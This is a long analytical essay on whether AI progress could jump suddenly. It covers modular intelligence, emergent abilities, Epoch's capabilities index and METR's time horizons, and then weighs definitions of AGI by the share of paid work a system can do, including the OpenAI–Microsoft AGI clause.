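Some models have separate parts by design, but these parts needn't correspond to the abilities that people would list. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several small networks called experts, and the model sends each piece of text to only a few of them. When the French company Mistral examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found that biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific articles used the experts in very similar proportions. The choice of expert depended more on features such as the indentation of computer code. Later that year,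 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found much clearer specialisation by subject in OLMoE, a model with more and smaller experts.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced individual calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of components estimated the size of the answer, while another calculated the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The model combined the two results to get 95. This method is more makeshift than the one children learn at school, and it shows that the model has specialised parts for arithmetic.

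Yet the component for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic, such as when the model worked out the year of a scientific journal from its volume number. The researchers also asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the model used many of the same components in all three languages to represent smallness and the idea of an opposite. The proportion of components shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

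A component can do one specialised job that the model uses across different tasks. Improving the component for last digits would improve both the model's arithmetic and its dating of journals, although a benchmark designer would probably list these as separate abilities.

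## Whether adding abilities one at a time would produce a jump

If intelligence is a collection of many modules, a jump seems unlikely. Hanson thinks one more module adds very little to a system with thousands of them, so the system's general ability should rise slowly.

The inference works if general ability is the average quality of the modules. But people mostly care about which tasks a system can complete, and one task may need many modules. To handle a customer's complaint, for example, a system has to understand the message, look up the order, apply the company's rules and write a tactful reply. A system that can do only three of these can't handle the complaint alone.

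### How steady progress can look sudden

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a complete mind has 100 modules, and each task needs k of them, picked at random. A system with N modules can do a task only if it has every module the task needs. The share of tasks it can do is

$$\text{share} = \binom{N}{k} \Big/ \binom{100}{k}$$

where the first term counts the sets of k modules that the system has, and the second counts all the possible sets.

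| Modules in place | Each task needs 1 | Each task needs 5 | Each task needs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 3% | almost none |
| 80 | 80% | 32% | 0.7% |
| 90 | 90% | 58% | 10% |
| 95 | 95% | 77% | 32% |
| 99 | 99% | 95% | 80% |

If each task needs one module, the share of tasks the system can do rises in proportion to the number of modules, as the argument against a jump assumes. But if each task needs 20, the system can do almost none of the tasks for most of its development. Suppose developers add one module a month for 100 months. After 80 months the system can do 0.7% of tasks, and after 95 months it can do 32%. It gains the other 68% in the last five months. Someone who tracked only the share of tasks would probably think the developers had made a major discovery, even though they had added modules at the same pace throughout.

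The curve is steep partly because every task needs modules from across the mind. Suppose instead that the modules form five groups of 20, for fields such as law, medicine and engineering, and that every task needs all the modules in one group. If developers finish one group before starting the next, their system will do 20% of tasks after 20 months and 40% after 40 months. Progress is also smoother if some tasks need fewer modules than others. If a third of tasks need one module, a third need five and a third need 20, the system can do 18% of tasks with 50 modules, 38% with 80 and 68% with 95.

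The table shows that a mind made of many parts could still improve in a jump. It isn't a forecast, because nobody knows how many modules a real task needs or how much different tasks overlap in the modules they need. To rule out a jump, Hanson would have to show that most valuable tasks need few modules, or that developers can complete the modules one field at a time.

### The last missing part

The illustration treats all modules as equally important, but nearly every task might depend on the same one. A system with the other 99 would then be close to useless until its developers added that one. Long-term memory is a plausible candidate, because much paid work depends on remembering what happened last week.

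Hanson accepts this argument for brain emulations, which would be of little use until they fully worked, but he objects that ordinary software doesn't develop this way.

One reason is that people can supply abilities the system lacks. In the illustration with 20 modules per task, suppose a human assistant can supply any one missing module. With 90 modules in place, the system can do 10% of tasks alone and 36% with the assistant. With 95 modules, those shares rise to 32% and 74%, and with 99, the system and assistant can do every task. Progress is still uneven, but useful systems appear earlier and adding the final module makes less difference.

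Incomplete AI systems have also sold very well. Companies were paying for language models that wrote code and drafted letters while those models still had no lasting memory of their own. The income pays for more research, and developers learn from customers' complaints which part to work on. Developers will put a great deal of effort into a known missing part, so it can cause a jump only if it stays unsolved for a long time despite that effort and is then solved quickly. Byrnes expects roughly that to happen with the learning algorithm he believes is still undiscovered.

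However, the human assistant costs money and limits the speed of the work. If AI does 90% of a job and a person does the rest, that person can handle at most ten times as much work as before. At 99%, the limit is a hundred times as much. At 100%, human time no longer limits the work. So even if partial systems are common and profitable, going from nearly complete to complete automation could increase output enormously.

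Another reply is that parts improve by degrees. A system doesn't go from having no memory to having a perfect one, but that doesn't guarantee that its overall performance will improve gradually. Suppose a system must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time.

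One new ability could have a very wide effect. Suppose the system that succeeds at 90% of steps learns to notice its mistakes and can retry each failed step once. Its success rate per step rises to 99%, and its success rate on the whole task rises from 12% to 82%. Noticing mistakes is only one module among many, but it would help with nearly every long task.

### Emergent abilities

In the early 2020s, researchers argued about sudden gains in ability. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, called an ability "emergent" if smaller language models lacked it and larger ones had it. On one set of arithmetic problems, for instance, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost nothing right, and scores rose sharply once the model reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Many people took such examples as a sign that larger models might acquire dangerous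 abilities without warning.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that abilities usually seemed to appear suddenly because of how they were scored. Suppose a five-digit answer earns credit only if every digit is right. If a model's accuracy on each digit improves from 50% to 90%, its score goes from 3% to 59%. With partial credit, the same improvement looks gradual. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for its sums, the sharp rise disappeared.

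This explained the graphs well, but the suddenness still matters. Partial credit helps researchers see an ability coming, but the all-or-nothing score is often closer to what a user experiences. An accountant, for example, needs the whole number to be right.

Later work supported parts of both positions. Also in 2023, Maya Okawa and colleagues trained an image generator on simple objects with varying features such as shape and colour. The generator learned each feature gradually, but its ability to combine them in new ways appeared suddenly, because its success at a combination was roughly the product of its success at the separate features. The same multiplication that applies to modules therefore appeared in an actual trained network, although a very small one.

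In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models stayed near chance on some tests until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level. This remained true with smoother scoring, so all-or-nothing marking can't explain every threshold. In the same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that developers can sometimes predict a sudden gain on a task before it happens. They gave small models extra training on the task, which made the ability appear at a smaller size, and used the results to predict whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

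### The trend in capability scores

A jump in general ability would have to show up across many tasks, so the Epoch Capabilities Index is better than any single test for detecting one. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's previous record by five points. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November described this as faster than the earlier trend.

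At 14 points a year, five points is about four months of progress. Even if Fable 5.2 had come out on the same day as the previous record holder, it would have been only four months ahead. Its lead was also brief. About a week after Fable 5.2's release, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beside it at the top of the index.

The threshold for a jump is partly a matter of choice. When AI Impacts studied the history of other technologies, it looked for advances worth at least ten years of earlier progress, which would be 140 points on this index. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. At that rate, 140 points would be 28 doublings, or tasks about 268 million times longer. That threshold makes little sense in a field that moves this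 fast. A year's progress in one release, or 14 points, seems more reasonable, and Fable 5.2 gained about a third of that.

The comparison assumes that a point represents the same improvement everywhere on the index. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those numbers don't affect the comparison, because doubling every score would double both the gain and the yearly trend. Stretching one part of the scale more than another would affect it. On the index's S-shaped curve, a rise in a benchmark score from 50% to 73% counts as much as a rise from 88% to 95%. Other curves fit the data about as well and would give different gaps between models. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares this to asking whether the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 is really as large as the step from 130 to 145. If the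 top of the index were stretched to twice its length, Fable 5.2's gain would equal nearly nine months of progress instead of four.

The index may also hide jumps, because benchmark designers choose problems that current models can partly solve. Lewis points out that if AI progress sped up while new benchmarks covered a wider range of difficulty, the scores might still rise in a straight line. The calculation can separate these two changes only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape.

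The clearest change so far is in the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the scores of the leading models and estimated from the data where the second line began, which was April 2024. Progress after that date was 1.95 times as fast as before, just below the doubling they required to count it as an acceleration. On simulated data in which progress never accelerated, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. So even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would raise the odds of one by a factor of only about 2.6.

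Lewis suggests another explanation for the acceleration in 2024, which is that the tests changed. Reasoning models and many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step problems arrived that year. The newer benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. As with the 20-step task, a small improvement at each step produces a large improvement in the score. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, and the acceleration may well be real. Either way, no single model stood far above the trend as it became steeper.

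### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit group that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a person needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. In METR's original paper, Thomas Kwa and colleagues (2025) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

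| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 53 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The time horizon has been doubling more quickly. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought a much larger gain was possible in 2025, with the horizon reaching about eight hours by August, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Progress was faster than before but included no very large jumps.

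Claude Opus 4.6 looks more like a jump. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon of any AI model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later, Opus 4.6 had already reached about half that (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Its horizon was about 2.5 times that of Opus 4.5, which had come out two and a half months earlier. That increase equals about nine months of progress if horizons double every seven months, or about five if they double every four.

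But the measurement is very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could have been barely better than Opus 4.5 or ahead of it by more than two years of progress on the seven-month trend. METR had too few long tasks to narrow this range, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Later assessments depend more on judgement. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and considered the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement". In November, it assessed Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2. METR called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check. That step could be a jump or several months of ordinary progress.

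METR also extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focused on the abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse when they had to use judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

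The choice of unit matters even more here than for Epoch's index. Lewis notes that if a model's ability were simply proportional to its time horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a scale that counts doublings, the same step is a little over one doubling among many. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also needn't be equally hard each time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A steadily improving model will therefore move through that range very quickly, and its horizon will seem to leap from 3 minutes to 30. The next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to five hours, is much harder.

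The overall trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow, but that error would affect all the models' horizons and leave the trend much the same.

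METR's data also suggest why models fail. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, it would have succeeded in all six of METR's usual attempts at a task only about 2% of the time, so its failures weren't just bad luck at random steps. It seems to have had everything some tasks required but lacked something others required, as the module illustration assumes, though some tasks may just have been harder overall.

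If real jobs require more abilities than METR's tasks do, AI should be much further behind on those jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares horizons estimated from Epoch's index with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the horizons estimated from the index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. OpenAI's horizon for real work also grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had to convert one kind of score into another. Still, steady progress on METR's tasks doesn't establish that progress on whole jobs will be steady. It could be slow for now and then speed up as AI gains the last few abilities it needs.

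### Fast growth without a jump

If an ability has doubled every four months for years, it is growing very fast, but the next doubling continues the trend and isn't a jump. The distinction matters to forecasters because they can use past data to anticipate fast growth, whereas a jump would break the pattern they rely on. It matters less to people who have to adapt, since they may have equally little time in both cases.

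In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, defined the speed of AI's takeoff as a length of time. It runs from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He estimated that developers would need roughly 10,000 times as much effective computing power for the second as for the first, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. If effective computing power grew tenfold every year, crossing the gap would take four years. If AI helped raise that growth to a hundredfold every year, it would take two.

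Davidson gave a 50% chance that the crossing would take less than three years, a 25% chance of less than one year, and a 10% chance of less than three months. Most of this speed didn't depend on a jump. In his model, AI takes over more and more tasks as computing power grows, and it speeds up research along the way.

In the module illustration, developers always add one module a month, but Davidson's measure, the time AI takes to go from 20% of tasks to all of them, varies widely. It is 80 months if each task needs one module, 27 months if each needs five, and seven months if each needs 20. A short takeoff by this measure therefore isn't evidence that anyone has discovered a single key to intelligence. The measure also doesn't show how the gains are spread over that time. In a three-year takeoff, AI could gain the remaining 80% of tasks evenly, or gain almost none for 35 months and the rest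 in the last month.

AI that speeds up AI research could make progress rapid whether intelligence is one capacity or many. If there are many capacities, AI might write the modules, and at ten times the earlier pace, the final seven months in the illustration would shrink to about three weeks. If there is only one, AI might help to find it. A thousand AI researchers could do the 30 person-years of work in Byrnes's slowest forecast in 11 days if they could divide it perfectly.

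Feedback of this kind can turn fast growth into a jump. Suppose, for illustration, that the next 14 points on Epoch's index take a year, and that each gain of 14 points makes research 50% faster. The following gains would take 8 months, then about 5, then less than 4. After two and a half years the index would have risen by more than 56 points, compared with 35 at a constant pace. Progress would become infinitely fast after three years unless something slowed it, so some limit would have to take effect before then, such as a shortage of chips or experiments that take a fixed amount of time.

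Some of this feedback may have begun. Newsroom America reports that, according to METR, AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

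It is unclear whether Anthropic's models show a jump, faster growth or both. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of the models' scores and suggested that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep, fits the points quite well. However, a line that can both shift and change slope will fit almost any short series of points. Scores from several more models would help, because they should return to the old slope if there was only a jump.

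AI could also double the speed of research without doing all of it. If AI makes 60% of the work six times as fast and leaves the other 40% unchanged, research takes half as long. Even if that 60% took no time, research would be only 2.5 times as fast. To speed research up much more, AI has to take over the work that still depends on people, and METR's tests suggest that this includes deciding what is worth measuring. If AI learns to do that well, research could speed up greatly in a short time, even if the ability improved gradually.

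## Defining AGI by the share of paid work it can do

If intelligence is a patchwork, there may be no one discovery that makes an AI system general. People still want to know when AI will be able to do most of what workers do, and nobody can judge a forecast of AGI without an agreed test. One such test is economic task coverage, which is the share of paid work (weighted in a stated way) that a system can do to a stated standard and cost. A single learning algorithm and a collection of ten thousand separate programs would have the same coverage if they could do the same work. So Byrnes and Hanson could agree that a system had passed the test and still disagree about what was inside it.

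### From the employment test to OpenAI's Charter

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass it, AI programs would have to do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines did acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces his sample of 22 jobs, which ranges from paralegal and geographer to dishwasher and roofer's helper. At least eight of the 22 are mainly manual, so a program that could only operate a computer would fail. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He answered that human-level AI has to mean being able to do all of those jobs, because humans do them.

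No single human does all of these jobs, though. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, suggests a fixed list of important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for truck drivers. This test compares an AI with the whole workforce. MIRI concedes that it is a bit unfair, because probably nobody could pass every exam on a long list.

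Exams also have a weakness that actual work doesn't. The computer scientist Ernest Davis warns that people developed them to compare humans with each other. A driving test can be short because the examiner knows that the candidate can recognise a child, understand a shouted warning and remember yesterday's roadworks. An AI might pass the test without being able to do any of these things.

Testing AI on a long list of jobs is appealing partly because shorter tests have failed. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort, but the machines that later beat the best players could only play chess. A system is unlikely to pass a test of many jobs with one trick, because a shortcut that works for chess probably won't work for bookkeeping.

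MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" that combines the best specialised programs, and denies that it would have general intelligence, because it might not cope with new kinds of problem or apply what it learned in one subject to another. With enough programs, it could still pass the employment test, which MIRI nevertheless prefers to the alternatives. Nilsson wanted developers to build general-purpose systems that people could teach, but the test doesn't require this. That doesn't matter much for predicting unemployment, but it matters more for predicting how the system would handle a job that isn't on the list.

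In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is stricter than Nilsson's test about quality, since the systems must do the work better than humans, not just acceptably. It is more lenient about breadth, since "most" could mean just over half. The plural "systems" leaves open whether one system has to do all the work.

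Journalists often make small changes to this wording that alter which systems qualify. Fortune (2025) described AGI under this definition as a system that performs most valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), in the same magazine, described it as one that performs all economically valuable work at least as well as a human. A system that equalled people at every office task but could do no physical work would meet the first version but not the second. It would also fail the original, which requires a system to outperform humans.

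### How to calculate coverage

Suppose an economy has four groups of tasks, and a system can do the first and the last:

| Task group | Share of wages | Share of hours | Can the system do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and advice | 40% | 20% | Yes |
| Sales and office work | 30% | 30% | No |
| Care and cleaning | 20% | 40% | No |
| Record-keeping | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| **Covered by the system** | **50%** | **30%** | |

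Coverage is the total weight of the tasks that the system can do:

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_i w_i d_i$$

Here wᵢ is the share of all wages (or hours) that goes to task i, and dᵢ is 1 if the system does the task well enough and cheaply enough, and 0 otherwise. A rival system that could do the two middle groups would also cover 50% of wages, but it would cover 70% of hours, far more than the first system. Wages are the better weight for estimating how much employers could save, and hours are better for estimating how much of people's working time AI could take over. Counting every task equally is harder to defend, because splitting a task in two would double its weight, just as splitting a benchmark would in Epoch's index.

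Counting jobs instead of tasks can change the measured share even more. A system that can do nine of the ten equally important tasks in each of ten jobs covers 90% of the tasks but none of the jobs. If the ten tasks it can't do all belonged to one job, it would cover 90% of both. The zero in the first case would be misleading, since an employer could give the ten leftover tasks to one person.

The definition also needs to specify which workers the program's quality is compared with. A program that translates better than 60% of professional translators outperforms a typical translator but not a good one. Reliability may matter more than average quality, because a program that prepares most tax returns perfectly and invents figures in the rest isn't doing an accountant's job.

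Cost can change how much paid work a model covers even when its ability stays the same. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, costs $10 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $50 per million of output, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026). A task that used two million tokens of input and 100,000 of output would cost $25. If the model succeeded half the time, each success would cost $50 on average, before the employer paid anyone to spot the failures. That is less than an afternoon of legal work usually costs but more than an hour of data entry does. If the price fell by half, the same model would count as covering more tasks.

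Whether a system reaches the threshold can depend on whether physical work counts. Suppose physical work accounts for 40% of wages, and an AI can do 80% of the rest. The AI can do 80% of cognitive work but only 48% of all paid work, just short of "most". The Charter's definition doesn't exclude physical work.

Finally, the task list needs a date. In 1800 about three-quarters of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2% do. Measured against the 1800 list, tractors and other machines cover most of the economy, though nobody considers them generally intelligent. Updating the list every year can instead understate what machines can do. When machines do a task very cheaply, employers stop paying people for it, so its share of wages shrinks and people move to work that machines can't do. José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher, expects AI to create new kinds of tasks for people in this way,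 and gives the example of staff who once looked after a handful of clients and now oversee enormous numbers with the help of software. If the weights followed human wages closely enough, AI could keep taking over work while its measured coverage stayed low. Nilsson saw part of this problem. He noted that many jobs would disappear, as making buggy whips had, and proposed testing whether machines could do a job instead of whether they had replaced the workers. The simplest solution is to fix the list at a stated date, such as all paid work in 2025, but 100% coverage would then not mean that people had nothing left to do.

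Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses formal definitions to reach a more general version of this conclusion. A claim that a system is AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies the set of tasks, how much each counts, how to measure performance and what resources the system may use. Majumdar also argues that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status as AGI. Such a change matters much less for coverage itself. Moving 1% of the total weight from one task to another changes coverage by at most one percentage point, though this could take a system from 50.4% to 49.4%, and so below a 50% threshold. Publishing the percentage is therefore more informative than announcing whether a system has passed.

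### Every task or every occupation

Experts give very different forecasts depending on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, including 2,778 of them in 2023. It asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. Both groups had to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt. The table shows when the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance:

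| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Researchers gave even the latest of these dates in 2023, before reasoning models existed, so the dates are now mainly of historical interest. The gap between the two forecasts is still instructive because they should be almost the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come very close.

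The questions about occupations came after others about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have reminded people of practical difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. Whatever the cause, the year in which experts are said to expect AGI may depend on which question is reported. The forecasts also shifted between 2022 and 2023, by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations.

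### Ability profiles and levels

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published a test for AGI that doesn't mention work. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the range and skill of a well-educated adult's mind. The test scores ten abilities, including mathematics, reading and writing, reasoning about new problems, vision, hearing and speed. These abilities come from a theory of human intelligence that builds on John Carroll's hierarchy. GPT-4 averaged 27% across the ten, and GPT-5 averaged 58%.

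Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets a strong ability make up for a missing one. The proposed alternative uses a family of averages:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The s values are the scores on n abilities, and p controls how much a weak score matters. For a system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another, the ordinary average (p = 1) is 50. As p approaches 0 the formula gives the geometric mean, which is 30, and at p = −1 it gives 18. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5's score falls from 58% to 24% by this measure, and GPT-4's falls from 27% to 7%.

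Most of GPT-5's fall comes from a single zero, for storing long-term memories. Any set of scores that includes a zero has a geometric mean of zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If the model had scored 1% for memory, its geometric mean would have been about 40%, so the measure is very sensitive to small differences between scores near zero. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on a difficult reasoning benchmark, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. But percentages on different tests measure different things, so this could easily be a coincidence.

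Fourati is right that an average can hide a crucial weakness, but economic task coverage deals with this more directly, without anyone having to choose a value of p. A system without long-term memory can't do a job that requires it, so its coverage is lower by that job's weight, but it loses nothing for jobs that don't require memory. An ability profile is still more useful to developers because it shows them what is missing. It also doesn't change when wages do.

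Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the single threshold with a scale. A system is "Emerging" if it is at least somewhat better than an unskilled person, "Competent" if it matches the median skilled adult, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues rate narrow and general systems separately. They rated AlphaFold as superhuman at its one task, but the ChatGPT of 2023 as only an Emerging AGI. A Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and it may be far better at some.

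The scale specifies whom an AI has to outperform, which the Charter leaves open. But testing an AI on "most cognitive tasks" still requires listing the tasks and weighting them, and Morris and colleagues didn't supply a finished test. They also leave out physical work and treat autonomy separately, so a model could be a Competent AGI on their scale without meeting the Charter's definition.

### Objections to an economic definition

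Goldfeder and colleagues object that the Charter's definition isn't general, because it covers only tasks with economic value, and that nobody can assess it, because the set of tasks keeps growing. They think the first objection matters because the wrong name for a field's goal can lead researchers to aim too low, though they expect some readers to dismiss it as a quibble about words. They have a point about tasks that no human can do, since nobody earns a wage for them and a system that could do them would get no credit, however valuable the results were.

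Still, they mention economic value as one way to define the "useful" tasks in their own proposal. If they chose it, they would need much the same list of tasks and weights as the definition they reject requires.

The second objection applies to a test that has no fixed list. If the list is fixed at a stated date, testers can try a sample of the tasks, just as pollsters question a sample of voters. If they drew 400 tasks at random, giving better-paid tasks a proportionally higher chance of selection, they could estimate coverage by wages to within about five percentage points. It would be harder to obtain realistic versions of the tasks, pay experts to judge the results and keep the tasks out of the training data. These practical problems are serious, but they don't make the definition impossible to assess.

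Morris and colleagues add that some activities, such as art or understanding other people's feelings, require intelligence but have no clear market price. Parents who look after their own children do similar work to a paid nanny, but weighting work by wages leaves out their hours. Mathematicians are paid, but their share of all wages is so small that proving the Riemann hypothesis would add almost nothing to a system's coverage.

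For the same reason, coverage is a poor measure of danger. Astra was the first model that OpenAI classed as "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Very few people do this for a living, so the ability would hardly raise the model's coverage. Governments that want warning of such abilities need to test for them separately.

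### A definition worth billions of dollars

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. For years OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, and Fortune reported that Microsoft worried about a premature announcement.

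The Charter's definition was too vague for a contract. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed on a different test in 2023. Under that test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

Lawyers can check a profit figure more easily than a claim that a system can do most economically valuable work, but profit is a poor measure of ability. Apple makes roughly $100 billion a year selling phones and other products. A system that could do every job might earn little if several companies offered equally good systems and competed on price.

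In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified that AGI had been reached. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. The panel's verdict would therefore have been worth a great deal of money, but the announcement didn't include a definition for the panel to apply. In February 2026 the companies said only that the contractual definition and the process hadn't changed.

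Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the need to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied. Quartz (2026) likewise reported that Microsoft's obligations no longer depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Sam Altman also published new principles for the company that month. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), AGI was less prominent in them than in the Charter.

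OpenAI could now talk about AGI much more freely. On 3 September 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes this exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

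It wasn't clear which definition Brockman had in mind. Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) compared the launch with the Charter's definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) instead used "generally smarter than humans", which also appears in OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*. An AI could meet the second definition without being able to do most paid work, for example if it had no way to control a robot.

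Brockman also told reporters that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but it had arrived in bits and pieces. This should not surprise anyone who defines AGI by coverage. A rise in a system's coverage from 49% to 51% crosses the halfway line, but employers may notice it no more than a rise from 47% to 49%.

OpenAI supported its claims for Astra mostly with evidence that doesn't measure the share of paid work it can do. The model scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems that bears more on Chollet's definition of intelligence than on the Charter's. Franzen cautions that such scores depend heavily on the software around a model. The chip company NVIDIA had already reached 100% on the benchmark's public problems by adding memory and other tools to Claude Opus 5, which scored only about 30% without them. On part of OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary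 computer programs, Astra completed 72.6% of tasks and took about 40 minutes on each. OpenAI does have a benchmark of economically valuable tasks, GDPval, but TechRepublic noticed that the company left it out of the launch materials.

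## How much paid work AI systems can do now

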